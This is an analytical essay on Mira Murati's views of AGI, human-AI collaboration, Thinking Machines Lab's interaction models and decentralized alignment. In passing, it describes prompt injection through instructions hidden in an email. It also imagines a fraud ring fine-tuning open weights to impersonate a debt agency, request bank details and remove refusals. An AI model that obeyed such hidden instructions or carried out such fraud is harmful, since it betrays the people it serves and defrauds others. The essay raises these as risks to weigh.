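# Mira Murati's public vision of AGI and human–AI collaboration

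## Who Murati is and what she means by AGI

Mira Murati is an Albanian-born engineer who led the technical work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, until 2024. She now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. In interviews since 2023 she has described a future in which increasingly capable AI adds to human knowledge and creativity and follows human values. In her OpenAI interviews she called the goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is roughly AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work about as well as people. Thinking Machines does not use the term in its launch text of February 2025 or its long essay of July 2026.

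Murati worked at Tesla and then on virtual reality before joining OpenAI in 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory of 40 or 50 people. She was drawn by the prospect of general intelligence. *Who is Mira Murati?* (Robison and Lev-Ram, 2023) quotes her as saying that she "wasn't sure it was going to happen" but thought that even getting close would produce incredible things. She became chief technology officer in 2022, overseeing the research, product and safety teams. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Murati stood in for him for a few days before he returned with her support. She resigned on 25 September 2024 to make room for "my own exploration", according to her farewell note, quoted in *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down* (Brice, 2024). On 18 February 2025 she announced Thinking Machines Lab, which had about 30 employees,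 including former OpenAI colleagues.

### The record

Murati's own words come mostly from interviews, most of them from 2023 and 2024. She was then an officer of OpenAI and usually said "we", so her answers are partly statements of company policy. After she left, she said little in public. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* described her June 2026 Bloomberg interview as her first major media appearance in roughly a year and a half. A partial transcript, *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026), is the best evidence of how she now talks about AGI and human–AI collaboration when pressed, though much of it concerns the 2023 board crisis and how AI companies should govern themselves.

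Murati shared Thinking Machines Lab's July 2026 essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, but the lab's site names no author for it, and the lab's launch text is also unsigned. As chief executive, she presumably stands behind both texts, and they are good evidence of what the lab has committed itself to. But nobody outside the company knows who chose the words, so the texts are poor evidence of her personal vocabulary. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) nevertheless attributes to Murati personally a line from the launch text, "research productivity is paramount".

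### The definition

Murati gave her fullest definition of AGI in spring 2023, in O'Brien's Associated Press interview *OpenAi CTO Talks Shepherding ChatGPT*. Asked what the term meant for OpenAI, she said the company usually meant "highly autonomous systems that are capable of producing economic output, significant economic output". She then rephrased this as systems that can generalize across different domains, and added, "It's human-level capability."

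The definition has four conditions. The system must work largely without a person directing each step, produce work with substantial market value, move between fields, as a chess program cannot, and perform at about the level of a person. All four concern what the system does. The definition doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to think the way people do, although Robison and Lev-Ram describe AGI as a computer that can understand, learn and think just like a human. Murati told O'Brien that OpenAI wanted its models to have a robust, human-like understanding of the world, and that adding images to text and training larger systems were ways to get there. However, she was describing how OpenAI was pursuing AGI, not adding a condition to the definition.

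The definition is close to the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, its statement of principles, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Murati cited the charter in August 2023, on stage with Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z, but paraphrased its definition as a computer system "able to autonomously perform the majority of intellectual work". Two months later, at a Wall Street Journal conference, she gave a third version. According to the interviewer's account in OODA Loop's *3 Ways Tomorrow's AI Will Differ From Today's Chatbots* (2023), she called AGI a system that can generalize across many domains and "would be equivalent to human work". This definition, as quoted, doesn't mention autonomy. She expected AGI to bring a great deal of productivity and economic value.

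| Definition | Autonomy | Level | Range of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Highly autonomous | Outperforms humans | Most economically valuable work |
| Murati to O'Brien, spring 2023 | Highly autonomous | Human level | Different domains, with significant economic output |
| Murati at a16z, August 2023 | Works autonomously | Able to perform the work | The majority of intellectual work |
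| Murati in OODA Loop, October 2023 | Not mentioned | Equivalent to human work | Many domains |

The four definitions differ only slightly, but the differences change which machines would qualify as AGI. A system that matched a competent translator, accountant and programmer, without beating any of them, could meet Murati's spring 2023 definition but would fail the charter's. The August version leaves out manual labour. "Significant" economic output is a much looser requirement than "most" valuable work because it specifies no share of the economy, so anyone applying it would first have to decide how much output counts.

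The October wording is not good evidence that Murati changed her mind. She was speaking live, and she had made autonomy part of the definition only two months earlier. People in the field also commonly use the term loosely. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, notes that definitions of AGI vary, and its examples range from a 1997 comparison with the complexity and speed of the human brain to a five-level scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023.

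Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive work. Murati's definitions of AGI require only that it match people, and even the charter's "outperform" means only doing better than people, by any margin, at most paid work. Journalists often conflate AGI and superintelligence. SiliconANGLE's report on her company, for example, described AGI as "machines that surpass humans in their thinking". Murati's answers in August 2023 were more careful. When Casado asked her to define AGI, she gave the definition about intellectual work. Later, asked to look up to ten years ahead, she said that if one extrapolated "really far out" the models would become "incredibly, incredibly powerful". In that answer she brought up OpenAI's team for "super alignment", the problem of keeping very powerful models in line with people's intentions.

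### How near, and how she has used the term since

Murati made her most sweeping statement about AGI to WIRED magazine in July 2023. As The Jerusalem Post reported it, she was convinced that AGI may be "the last and most important major technology that we built". Calling AGI the last major technology goes further than her definitions do, because it implies that machines would take over all or most of the work of inventing things. Human-level AI might be enough for that, since invention is a kind of cognitive work and people can run many copies of a program at once, but Murati did not explain the steps.

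She was much more guarded about dates. In spring 2023 she told O'Brien that OpenAI was "far from the point of having a safe, reliable, aligned AGI system", where "aligned" means that the system pursues the goals people intend. This estimate applies to AGI that people can trust, and AGI of any kind could be closer. In August, according to the a16z transcript, she saw no evidence that models would stop improving as developers added data and computing power. She called it "a different question" whether that alone would lead to AGI, and thought some other breakthroughs were probably necessary. She said the models of the day were at "intern level" on most tasks, and that the problem was reliability.

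The evidence that Murati forecast AGI by 2033 is weak. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executives Say AI Will Be Able to Do Any Job* reported that she and Altman had told the Wall Street Journal conference in October 2023 that AGI would come within ten years. But the interviewer, who was on the stage and is the better source, recalled that neither would give a concrete date, and "Maybe within the next 10 years?" appears in her account as a question.

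In June 2024, Murati did give a date, but for something narrower than AGI. In a conversation at Dartmouth's engineering school, where she had studied, she compared OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to a toddler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high school student. She said PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" would come next. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* quotes her reply when the interviewer asked how soon, "A year and a half, let's say." That pointed to the end of 2025. The forecast looks sound at least in mathematics, since by July 2026 her own company was writing that the most capable models were solving long-standing problems on their own. Because it covered only specific tasks and AGI requires generality, the forecast is consistent with what she said in December 2024, a little over two months after leaving OpenAI, when she allowed that AGI might be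 decades away but still called it "quite achievable".

After that, the company stopped using the term. In its launch text, which was still on its homepage in July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab promises to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable" but doesn't mention AGI. Murati herself used a term closer to AGI in July 2025, when the company announced that it had raised $2 billion. According to Maginative's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round*, she said the team was pursuing "collaborative general intelligence", which replaces "artificial" with a word about how people and machines work together. In May 2026 she went beyond AGI and said, "At some point we will have super-intelligent machines."

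### Autonomy

Two of Murati's three definitions of AGI from 2023 include autonomy. When Thinking Machines introduced itself in 2025, it gave autonomy less emphasis, saying it wanted to build systems that work with people "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* contrasted this with other companies founded by former OpenAI executives, including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which it described as more single-mindedly devoted to AI more powerful than humans. Murati had either given up the goal she described in 2023 or come to prefer a different way of reaching it.

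Some evidence supports the first reading. The company dropped the term AGI. In June 2026 Murati spoke of building AI systems "more like tools for thought", which is an odd way to describe a system defined by its ability to work by itself. When Bloomberg's Emily Chang suggested that she was "basically trying to build an AGI lab from scratch", Murati neither accepted nor rejected the label. She talked about advancing the frontier of AI and the value of having many different approaches to it.

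The evidence for a change of route is stronger. The word "solely" matters in the launch sentence, and later in the same text the company says it is building "models at the frontier of capabilities" because the most advanced models will bring the largest benefits. Murati said in the Bloomberg interview, "Autonomy is definitely a part of it, and it's a very important part." The July 2026 essay has a similar line: "What a machine does reliably on its own, it should do." She thought other laboratories had neglected human intent and the messiness of real interaction. Her company's interaction models, built to take in and produce sound, video and text continuously, are meant to fill that gap.

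Murati had discussed collaboration as early as August 2023, in the same conversation with Casado in which she defined AGI by autonomous work. She told him that people could already collaborate with ChatGPT "as if it was a companion, a partner, or a co-worker", and she expected future systems to operate autonomously while people supplied "direction and guidance and oversight". These ideas are compatible because autonomy, in her definition, is an ability of the system, and people can still choose to keep a human in the loop, steering or checking the system while it works.

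Murati's goal of very capable, general AI seems not to have changed, but she changed her mind, or at least her priorities, about what to work on first. She acknowledged that the alternative, developing AI "very autonomously" with little reliance on people's daily experience, was "quite a fast way" to make progress.

The change of route leaves open how long people will stay involved once systems can manage without them. Chang asked Murati whether there would come a point where humans no longer needed to be in the loop. *Mira Murati on AI safety* reproduces her answer, which was that the "more durable path" lay in keeping them there "for as long as we can" and in making sure that "this period" was very meaningful. Because "period" implies an end, the answer, taken with her remark of the month before about super-intelligent machines, suggests that she sees human participation as a stage to prolong.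 She may only have meant, though, that people should hold on to the role even after it stops being necessary. Her company's essay, published the following month, contains no such time limit and states that what machines should think about "must remain with us".

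## AI as an extension of human knowledge and creativity

Murati bases her case for keeping people involved on the idea that AI can add to what people know and create. In some interviews she describes AI as a tool that carries out a task a person sets and then judges. In others she describes it as a collaborator that shapes the work with the person as it proceeds. In June 2026 she also called it a tool for thought, meaning something that changes what people can think about. Each is a stronger claim than the last. A tool only has to save effort or improve a result, a collaboration is worthwhile only if the person and the machine do better together than either would alone, and a tool for thought has to change how the person thinks.

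### From assistants to a tandem bike

In *Language & Coding Creativity* (2022), published in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Murati wrote about GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. She asked, "Is the code a tool or an extension of the mind?" and left the question open. Most of her examples were tools. GPT-3 could turn a description of a web page into working code, and the image generator DALL·E could draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado. She wrote that such tools would not put designers out of work, because designers would "gain a team of assistants" for their most rote tasks and could concentrate on good ideas.

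In her 2023 interviews, Murati described AI as both a tool and a collaborator. Early that year, in Fast Company's *It's going to transform all of our lives*, she described AI as "amplifying our own creativity by collaborating with us" in the repetitive first stage of a project, which would leave people the higher-level work. In TIME's *The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* (2023), she said OpenAI had chosen dialogue for ChatGPT because a person who doubts an answer can object and the model can try again. In a Bloomberg interview from the same year, available as *Meet the Mind Behind ChatGPT* (2025), she said when asked that she could imagine a relationship with an AI "as a reliable tool that enhances my life". She also said that people were collaborating with machines more and more, so output would be "hybrid".

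By 2026 Murati had made collaboration the purpose of a company, and she was no longer satisfied with the usual phrase for it, "humans in the loop". On 3 June 2026 she said the phrase sounds "like a checkpoint" where somebody signs off on the machine's work. *Mira Murati on human-AI collaboration* gives her preferred image, "a tandem bike", on which both riders pedal, the stronger one pedals harder uphill, and both keep their hands on the wheel.

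Murati's tandem image clearly shows the person and the machine sharing the effort. But only the front rider steers a tandem, and she did not say which of them would steer if they disagreed. She also gave no reason for the weaker rider to stay on once the stronger one can climb the hill alone.

In the same conversation, *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter*, she gave the change from Roman to modern numerals as her example of a tool for thought. She said that multiplying with Roman numerals "would be miserable", whereas a child can do it quickly with today's. Unlike XXXVII × XXIV, 37 × 24 can be worked out in columns, because a modern digit's value depends partly on its position. The child can add 37 × 4 = 148 and 37 × 20 = 740 to get 888.

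Notation makes new thoughts possible, but only because people learn it and then do the thinking themselves. A child who asks a chatbot for 37 × 24 gets 888 but is no better at multiplying. AI could help people think for themselves or do the thinking for them. Murati called ChatGPT "kind of like a personal tutor" in Fast Company's *How OpenAI CTO Mira Murati became one of tech's most influential innovators*, and that use resembles learning notation. Her assistants for rote tasks are closer to a calculator. She seems to know that the better outcome isn't automatic, since she said in 2026 that it would take deliberate research and product work.

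### The Dartmouth remark

Murati's claim about creativity drew its sharpest criticism after her June 2024 conversation at Dartmouth. Dartmouth's *Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (2024) puts the audience at about 200. The talk turned to the entertainment industry, where screenwriters and actors had gone on strike the year before, partly over AI. "Some creative jobs maybe will go away," Murati said, adding that "maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place".

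*AI could kill creative jobs* (Lake, 2024) ends the quotation there, but Murati went on to add a condition, "if the content that comes out of it is not very high quality". This narrows her remark considerably, although she was still telling some people that their jobs had no good reason to exist. She also said that using AI as "a tool for education, creativity" would expand people's intelligence, creativity and imagination.

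Will Elliott (2024) quoted the condition in *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, a guest column in Dartmouth's student newspaper, but still accused Murati of confusing job performance with the job itself. Bad illustrations are a reason to want better illustrators, not to stop paying people to illustrate. He also pointed out that OpenAI had built its models on the work of the people she was talking about. Murati had no good answer to that in 2023. In the Bloomberg interview she said she did not know how one would account in practice for information created by everyone on the internet, and in October she told Robison and Lev-Ram that OpenAI was working with publishers on payment but had no solution.

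A few days after the Dartmouth video appeared, Murati posted a clarification on Twitter. 80 Level's *AI is Going to Kill "Some Creative Jobs", According to OpenAI's CTO* quotes her comparison of AI to spreadsheets, which changed accounting. She wrote that AI could write online ads and make generic images, and that people should distinguish "temporary creative tasks" from work that adds "lasting meaning and value to society". She said artists would stay in control and spend their time on the most important parts of their work. 80 Level, a site for game and digital artists, took this to mean that anything short of a museum piece deserved no protection.

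That reading is harsh, but Murati's clarification only partly answers Elliott. She drew the distinction he wanted by referring to tasks instead of jobs, but many creative people earn their living from the tasks she proposed to hand over. Lake cites a Wall Street Journal report that freelance postings on Upwork, Fiverr and similar platforms had fallen by as much as 21% since ChatGPT and its rivals were released. An illustrator who loses the ads and templates has more time for ambitious work but less income to support it.

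Elliott's deepest objection was that AI "replaces, not expands, imagination", and that imagination, like a muscle, weakens when it isn't used. He thought these systems produced something like an average of human work. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), published the same month as his column, supports part of this. In its experiment, some writers of very short stories could take ideas from a language model. Readers rated those stories as more creative, with the largest gains for the less creative writers, but the stories were also more alike. The experiment did not measure whether the writers' own imagination grew or shrank, which is what Murati and Elliott disagree about.

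### How interaction models work

If AI is to be a collaborator, a person has to be able to affect the work while it is going on. Murati complained in June 2026 that today's models are almost "deaf and blind" while they think. They work in turns. The user finishes a message, the model produces an answer, and until it finishes or someone interrupts, it takes in nothing new. Most voice assistants disguise this with a separate component that detects pauses and decides when the user's turn is over. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, a company post of May 2026, introduced a model named TML-Interaction-Small that has no fixed turns. It works in a rapid cycle:

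1. The system turns the latest 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and adds them to the record of the conversation.
2. The model generates 200 milliseconds of its own output, which can be speech, text or silence.
3. The next slice of input arrives and the cycle repeats, whether or not anyone has finished speaking.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that such a model cannot literally take in and produce tokens at once, but alternates between the two so fast that it seems to. He adds that the idea is not new, and the company itself cites earlier systems such as Moshi, which it describes as smaller and built for speed more than intelligence.

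Suppose a model is reading out a budget summary when the manager says, "No, not the March figures, use the ones we revised after the audit." The sentence takes five seconds. A turn-based model receives it as a single block, once the model has finished the summary or a pause detector has cut it off. An interaction model receives it in 25 slices of 200 milliseconds. "No" arrives in the first few slices, so the model can stop talking within a second. By about the tenth, it has heard that the March figures are wrong and can start looking for others. It can change course at each slice, although how well it does so depends on its training.

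The interaction model can't do long reasoning in 200 milliseconds, so it passes hard tasks, along with the whole conversation, to a second model in the background and adds the results to the conversation as they arrive. *Built-in conversational interactivity* lists the background model's architecture among the things the company has not disclosed, so outsiders can't tell how well a correction redirects reasoning already under way.

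The company's results show a model that is unusually responsive and somewhat less capable than the best slower ones:

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | GPT-realtime-2.0, highest reasoning | Gemini-3.1-flash-live, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before responding (seconds, lower is better) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| Handling interruptions and background speech (FD-bench V1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
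| Following instructions in spoken dialogue (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 26.8 |
| Questions about video (QIVD) | 54.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.7 |

On BigBench Audio, a test of spoken reasoning, the model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model, and the higher score matched the best competitors. The company also adapted tests that require a model to speak in response to something it sees. An ordinary voice system asked to count push-ups agrees but then stays silent, because it responds only to sound.

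Long sessions still strain the system because audio and video accumulate quickly, and a poor connection degrades its performance. The company's larger models are too slow to run this way. A more basic limit is that FD-bench plays recorded audio to a model and checks how it responds. The results show faster communication between person and machine, but none of the published tests measured whether the two produce better work together.

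### The argument from dispersed knowledge

The company wants a wider channel because of a theory about where useful knowledge is. Murati hinted at it in 2023, when she told Fast Company that one could make technological progress "in a vacuum" but might not be moving in the right direction. In June 2026 she spoke of bringing machine intelligence "closer to where the knowledge is". Thinking Machines Lab set out the full argument in its essay the following month. It has three premises and a conclusion:

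1. The knowledge that people use in productive work is tacit, local and always changing.
2. Nobody can gather such knowledge in one place.
3. AI needs this knowledge wherever goals are not fixed and some of the relevant information is hidden.
4. Therefore AI must itself be distributed, and must work with people.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) is about skills people have but cannot fully put into words. The lab's examples are a chef working out a recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging the goods and prices on display. The second premise comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners fail because they cannot collect what millions of people know about their own circumstances. On this view, a more intelligent planner or a single very capable AI would have the same trouble.

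The lab concedes that intelligence alone is enough in chess, where the strongest engines train purely by playing themselves, and in mathematics. The goal in both can be stated exactly, and nothing relevant is hidden. The concession also covers any other task for which someone can write down the goal and provide all the information, which includes a good deal of office work.

To show that people and machines improve each other, the lab describes how Toyota brought expert craftsmen back onto its automated production line in 2014. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the change, said that nobody can master a machine without "the knowledge and the skills to teach" it. The example supports the first premise, but it also complicates Murati's remarks from 2022 to 2024. Toyota's craftsmen kept their knowledge by doing work that machines could do. If that is how skill survives, designers who hand their rote tasks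 to AI may lose some of the skill they need to direct it.

### Whether people remain necessary

The weakest step in the argument is from distributed AI to AI that works with people. Hayek's argument counts against one mind that tries to know everything, but not against many AIs that each learn about one shop. An AI with access to a shop's cameras and till could test prices, track what sells and learn much of what the shopkeeper knows. It could do this even if she can't put her knowledge into words, because neural networks learn from examples and need no stated rules. The company's own product might speed this up. A model that continuously takes in video and audio is well placed to pick up tacit knowledge, and each correction teaches it something people may not need to explain again.

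The lab could rightly reply that knowledge keeps changing, so the learning never ends, but new knowledge comes from whoever does the work. If the AI sets the prices, it finds out first how customers respond. A better reply is that the shopkeeper should decide whether she wants more profit, shorter hours or a shop that her neighbours like, and an AI that knows her trade perfectly still has no right to decide that for her. This is a reason to keep people in charge even if the AI knows more than they do. The lab's plan to let organisations own and fine-tune their models gives them some of that control. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) covers the lab's first step, the open-weight model Inkling.

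Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more general case against relying on human knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision made progress for a while by building expert knowledge into their programs. Then general methods of search and learning, using far more computing power, overtook those programs. The lab accepts this lesson for its own engineering. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* reports that the lab cites Sutton in predicting that general models will outpace hand-built components for detecting turns in conversation.

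A model that learns from a shopkeeper's corrections is learning from data, which Sutton favours, so his lesson does not refute the essay. But it suggests that the approach will be slow, because a company can double its computing power much more easily than the hours people spend correcting a model. Where a model can practise alone and check its own results, it will probably improve faster without human corrections.

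Experiments on human–AI teams give limited support to Murati's picture of people and AI working in tandem. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved results when people outperformed the AI, but made results worse when the AI outperformed people. Teams did better at creating content than at making decisions, which gives some support to Murati's claim about creativity. However, most of the experiments used AI much weaker than today's, and few involved the live exchange she has in mind.

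Later medical trials fit the pattern. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) found that doctors made better decisions with GPT-4 than without it, but did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), about 1,300 members of the public were given written medical scenarios. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them.

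The second trial supports the lab's view more than it first appears to. The models working alone received the full scenario, while the people using them often left out important details or misunderstood the replies. The failure was in communication between people and models, which the lab says is the bottleneck. In real life, too, only patients know their symptoms, so the AI depends on them for that information. But a model that asked better questions would depend less on their judgment.

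Autonomous agents are improving quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, but that result is too old to show what agents can do now.

The index also doesn't measure how well a freelancer would do working with the same agent. Its projects come with a written brief and the necessary files, which makes them more like the lab's chess and mathematics than like running a shop. But clients paid people to do this work, so each project that an agent finishes alone to a professional standard is a counterexample to the company's claim, in its May 2026 post, that in "most real work" users cannot specify what they want and walk away.

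## Aligning AI with human values, and whose values

Even when a client can write down exactly what they want, it is still an open question whether an AI will reliably do what people intend, and whose intentions and values it should follow. The phrase "aligned with human values" covers both questions, but solving the first doesn't solve the second. A censor's model that deletes every criticism of the government, and nothing else, is perfectly reliable, but it follows the wrong people's values.

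In her OpenAI interviews, Murati talked mostly about reliability and treated the choice of values as something to consult people about, but by 2026 she and her company were putting that choice first.

### Human intentions at OpenAI

Murati raised both questions in February 2023, when she told TIME that the hard problems included getting a model "to do the thing that you want it to do" and making sure it was ultimately "in service of humanity". She called OpenAI "a small group of people" that needed far more input, from governments and regulators but also from philosophers, social scientists and artists. So she saw early that one company should not settle the values of AI alone, though in her account outsiders advise and regulate while the company still trains the model.

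That spring, in O'Brien's interview, which SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A* also carried, she said OpenAI wanted AGI "aligned with human intentions", so that AI systems would be "doing the things that we want them to do". "We" could mean OpenAI, its customers or humanity, which often want different things. By August her definition was narrower. She told Casado in the a16z conversation that alignment generally meant that a model follows "the user's intent", and she treated deliberate misuse as a separate safety issue. In October she told Robison and Lev-Ram that OpenAI's Super Alignment project was about keeping AI systems "always acting in accordance with our values". She did not explain in any of these interviews how OpenAI would choose when users, the company and the public disagreed.

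She was much more specific about the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to her account to Casado, it grew out of a worry that people who write down a goal for an AI will get it wrong, which could be very dangerous. It is safer to let people judge what the model does. OpenAI first put this into practice with GPT-3:

1. The company took prompts that customers had sent to the model.
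2. Contractors gave feedback for the model to learn from.
3. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on that feedback, which made it much more likely to do what the user wanted.

"Maybe that is all we need if we push this hard," Murati said. This was optimistic but reasonable as a remark about reliability, since the method had just produced ChatGPT. It leaves open whose values the model should have. She told O'Brien that the aim was to amplify "what's considered good behavior", and contractors working for OpenAI judged which behavior was good.

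Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, complains that the method works by "not learning any actual human's preference". He points to research in which people disagreed up to 35% of the time about which of two simple summaries was better. Suppose 65 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer and 35 prefer a tactful one. A model trained on their pooled ratings learns that blunt is better, so it will tend to be blunt with everyone.

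Murati's example from DALL·E involves both questions. OpenAI changed the proportions of women and men in the training images to reduce bias, but a different bias appeared because many of the images were sexual. Murati concluded from this failure of reliability that developers have to keep auditing every change they make. The change also required somebody at OpenAI to decide what proportions were right.

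### The case for decentralized alignment

In June 2026 Murati spoke directly about who decides. She said in *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* that the way people build AI today is "very concentrated". She wanted people to be able to weigh for themselves what works for them, without an authority that gives a "stamp of approval". The Thinking Machines Lab essay of the following month develops this into a proposal called decentralized alignment, under which many differently trained AIs carry the values of the people who own them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

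1. Human values are in the heads of individual people and "resist consolidation".
2. A single place that sets the values of everyone's AI is a source of power that somebody can capture. Even with good intentions, its owner will build in the owner's values.
3. A prompt, meaning the written instructions a user gives a model, changes the model's surface and leaves its deeper habits alone.
4. Therefore people who want AI to have their values must be able to shape the model weights, and should own them.

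The claim that values resist consolidation extends the lab's argument about dispersed knowledge, but the argument is weaker when applied to values. A shopkeeper may be unable to explain how she sets prices, but most people can say that they oppose torture or want more spent on schools. Elections and constitutions routinely consolidate values, though they do so crudely and leave minorities dissatisfied. This is a good reason to leave many, but not all, choices to individuals.

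On capture, the lab cites Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays about what happens to ordinary people when AI can do their work. The series starts from the fact that powerful institutions now need people. A government without productive citizens has no economy or army, and a company that wants talented staff has to pay them well. Drago and Laine compare a world with AGI to states that neglect their citizens because their money comes from natural resources rather than from taxing people's work. If AI did the work, governments and companies would lose much of their selfish reason to look after anyone.

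Drago and Laine's remedy is to avert catastrophes, diffuse AI widely and make institutions more democratic. Their approach to diffusion is very close to the lab's plan. *The Intelligence Curse* calls for easy fine-tuning, so that people and small businesses can have models with their own knowledge, judgement and taste. Its long-term aim is to align AI directly to individual users. But Drago and Laine put averting catastrophe first, because spreading powerful technology widely also helps people who want to do harm. Their proposed defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, which fine-tuning would not provide. Their company, Workshop Labs, joined Thinking Machines in 2026, so the lab is now citing its own colleagues, although they wrote the essays before that.

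The lab cites *Guardian Angels* for the claim about prompts. Gwern Branwen, an essayist on AI, last revised it in June 2026. He proposes a model that imitates one person's values and preferences and keeps training on that person's corrections. He thinks a prompt mostly helps a model find a behaviour it has already learned, and cannot teach it a really new one. He reports that chatbots fail to write like him even when given 100,000 tokens of his work. An hour spent correcting such a chatbot is also wasted, because the corrections do not change its weights.

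His other reason is security. If a user can change a chatbot's behaviour deeply by prompting it, so can an attacker who hides instructions in an email, since the model has no fixed rule for whose instructions to follow. A central provider therefore has to choose between limiting how much users can change the model and leaving it open to hijacking. Training the weights avoids this choice because it lets the owner change the model deeply without giving the same power to anyone who can send it messages.

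This is the best part of the lab's argument, though the evidence is mostly about style. *Inkling* (2026), which announced Thinking Machines' first model, describes the lab's own demonstration. Staff asked the model, also called Inkling, to retrain itself never to use the letter "e", which prompting alone could not reliably achieve. The model wrote the test and the training data, ran the training job and loaded the new weights. However, avoiding a letter is a habit rather than a value, and an organisation that wants its AI to be patient with elderly customers may get most of that from a good prompt.

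### Tinker and Inkling

The company had begun building the tools well before it published the argument. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. Tinker uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones (SiliconANGLE, 2025). For example, if a table of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can represent the change to it as the product of a 4,096 × 16 table and a 16 × 4,096 table. Together these have 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Several teams can share one copy of the large model and keep only their own small additions. Gwern expects LoRA to work well at first but to fall short of full fine-tuning once an owner has billions of tokens to train on.

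Tinker let customers modify models, and on 15 July 2026 the company released Inkling, a model of its own that they could modify. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) connects it with a line from the essay published the week before, "We believe in keeping the weirdness alive." Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. Anyone can download it, and the programmer Simon Willison notes that it has an Apache 2.0 licence, which also permits commercial use. The company says Inkling is not the strongest model available and presents it as a good base for customization.

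The company has been more cautious with the models that followed. It previewed Inkling-Small in July but withheld the weights until it had tested the model. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports the later open release. In November, Thinking Machines offered the next generation only through Tinker and promised to release the full weights the following week, after outside safety testing (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

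| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | Open at launch |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | Open after testing |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | Closed at launch, with open release planned a week later |

Until the lab released the weights for Inkling 2 Small, customers who fine-tuned the model could not download their own versions either, so they could customize it without owning the result. This period was meant to be short, but it shows that the lab still decides when customers gain ownership.

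Open weights also give less independence than the lab's essay suggests. At two bytes per parameter, Inkling takes up nearly two terabytes, so most people and small firms would have to rent the machines to run it. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, notes that developers who download an open-weight model do not see its training data. They can change Inkling's behavior but can't easily find out where it came from. Some of it may come from other laboratories. The lab complains in its essay that each new flagship model inherits the traits of the one that generated its training data, yet Axios reports that Inkling's final training used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

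### Three owners of one model

Suppose a debt-advice charity and a debt-collection agency both fine-tune Inkling. Each writes the replies it would want to send to a few thousand letters from people behind on payments, then trains its copy on the letters and replies. A woman who has missed three payments writes to both. She gets advice from the charity's model to pay her rent first, with an explanation of which charges she can dispute. The agency's model produces a plan that recovers most of the debt within a year. Both models work as their owners intend, and no AI company has any special right to settle the legitimate disagreement between the two organisations, so the example favours the lab so far.

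A fraud ring could download the same weights, train its copy to write letters that look like the agency's and ask for bank details, and train away any tendency to refuse. That model would also be aligned with its owner. If the ring used Tinker, Thinking Machines could close its account, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *Guardian Angels* raised the same worry about Gwern's proposal, asking whether someone could train a model to copy a successful scammer.

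Even without the fraud ring, the woman has a problem, because she owns none of these models, and neither do the agency's clerks. If values are in individual heads and resist consolidation, an agency can't consolidate the values of its 5,000 employees any more than OpenAI can consolidate those of its users. In practice the managers will choose the training letters. Gwern avoids this difficulty by having each model imitate one person, but an organisation contains many people. Drago and Laine's argument is also awkward for the lab here, because an agency that owns a model trained on its clerks' best letters needs fewer clerks. Their bargaining power falls just as it would if the agency rented the model from OpenAI.

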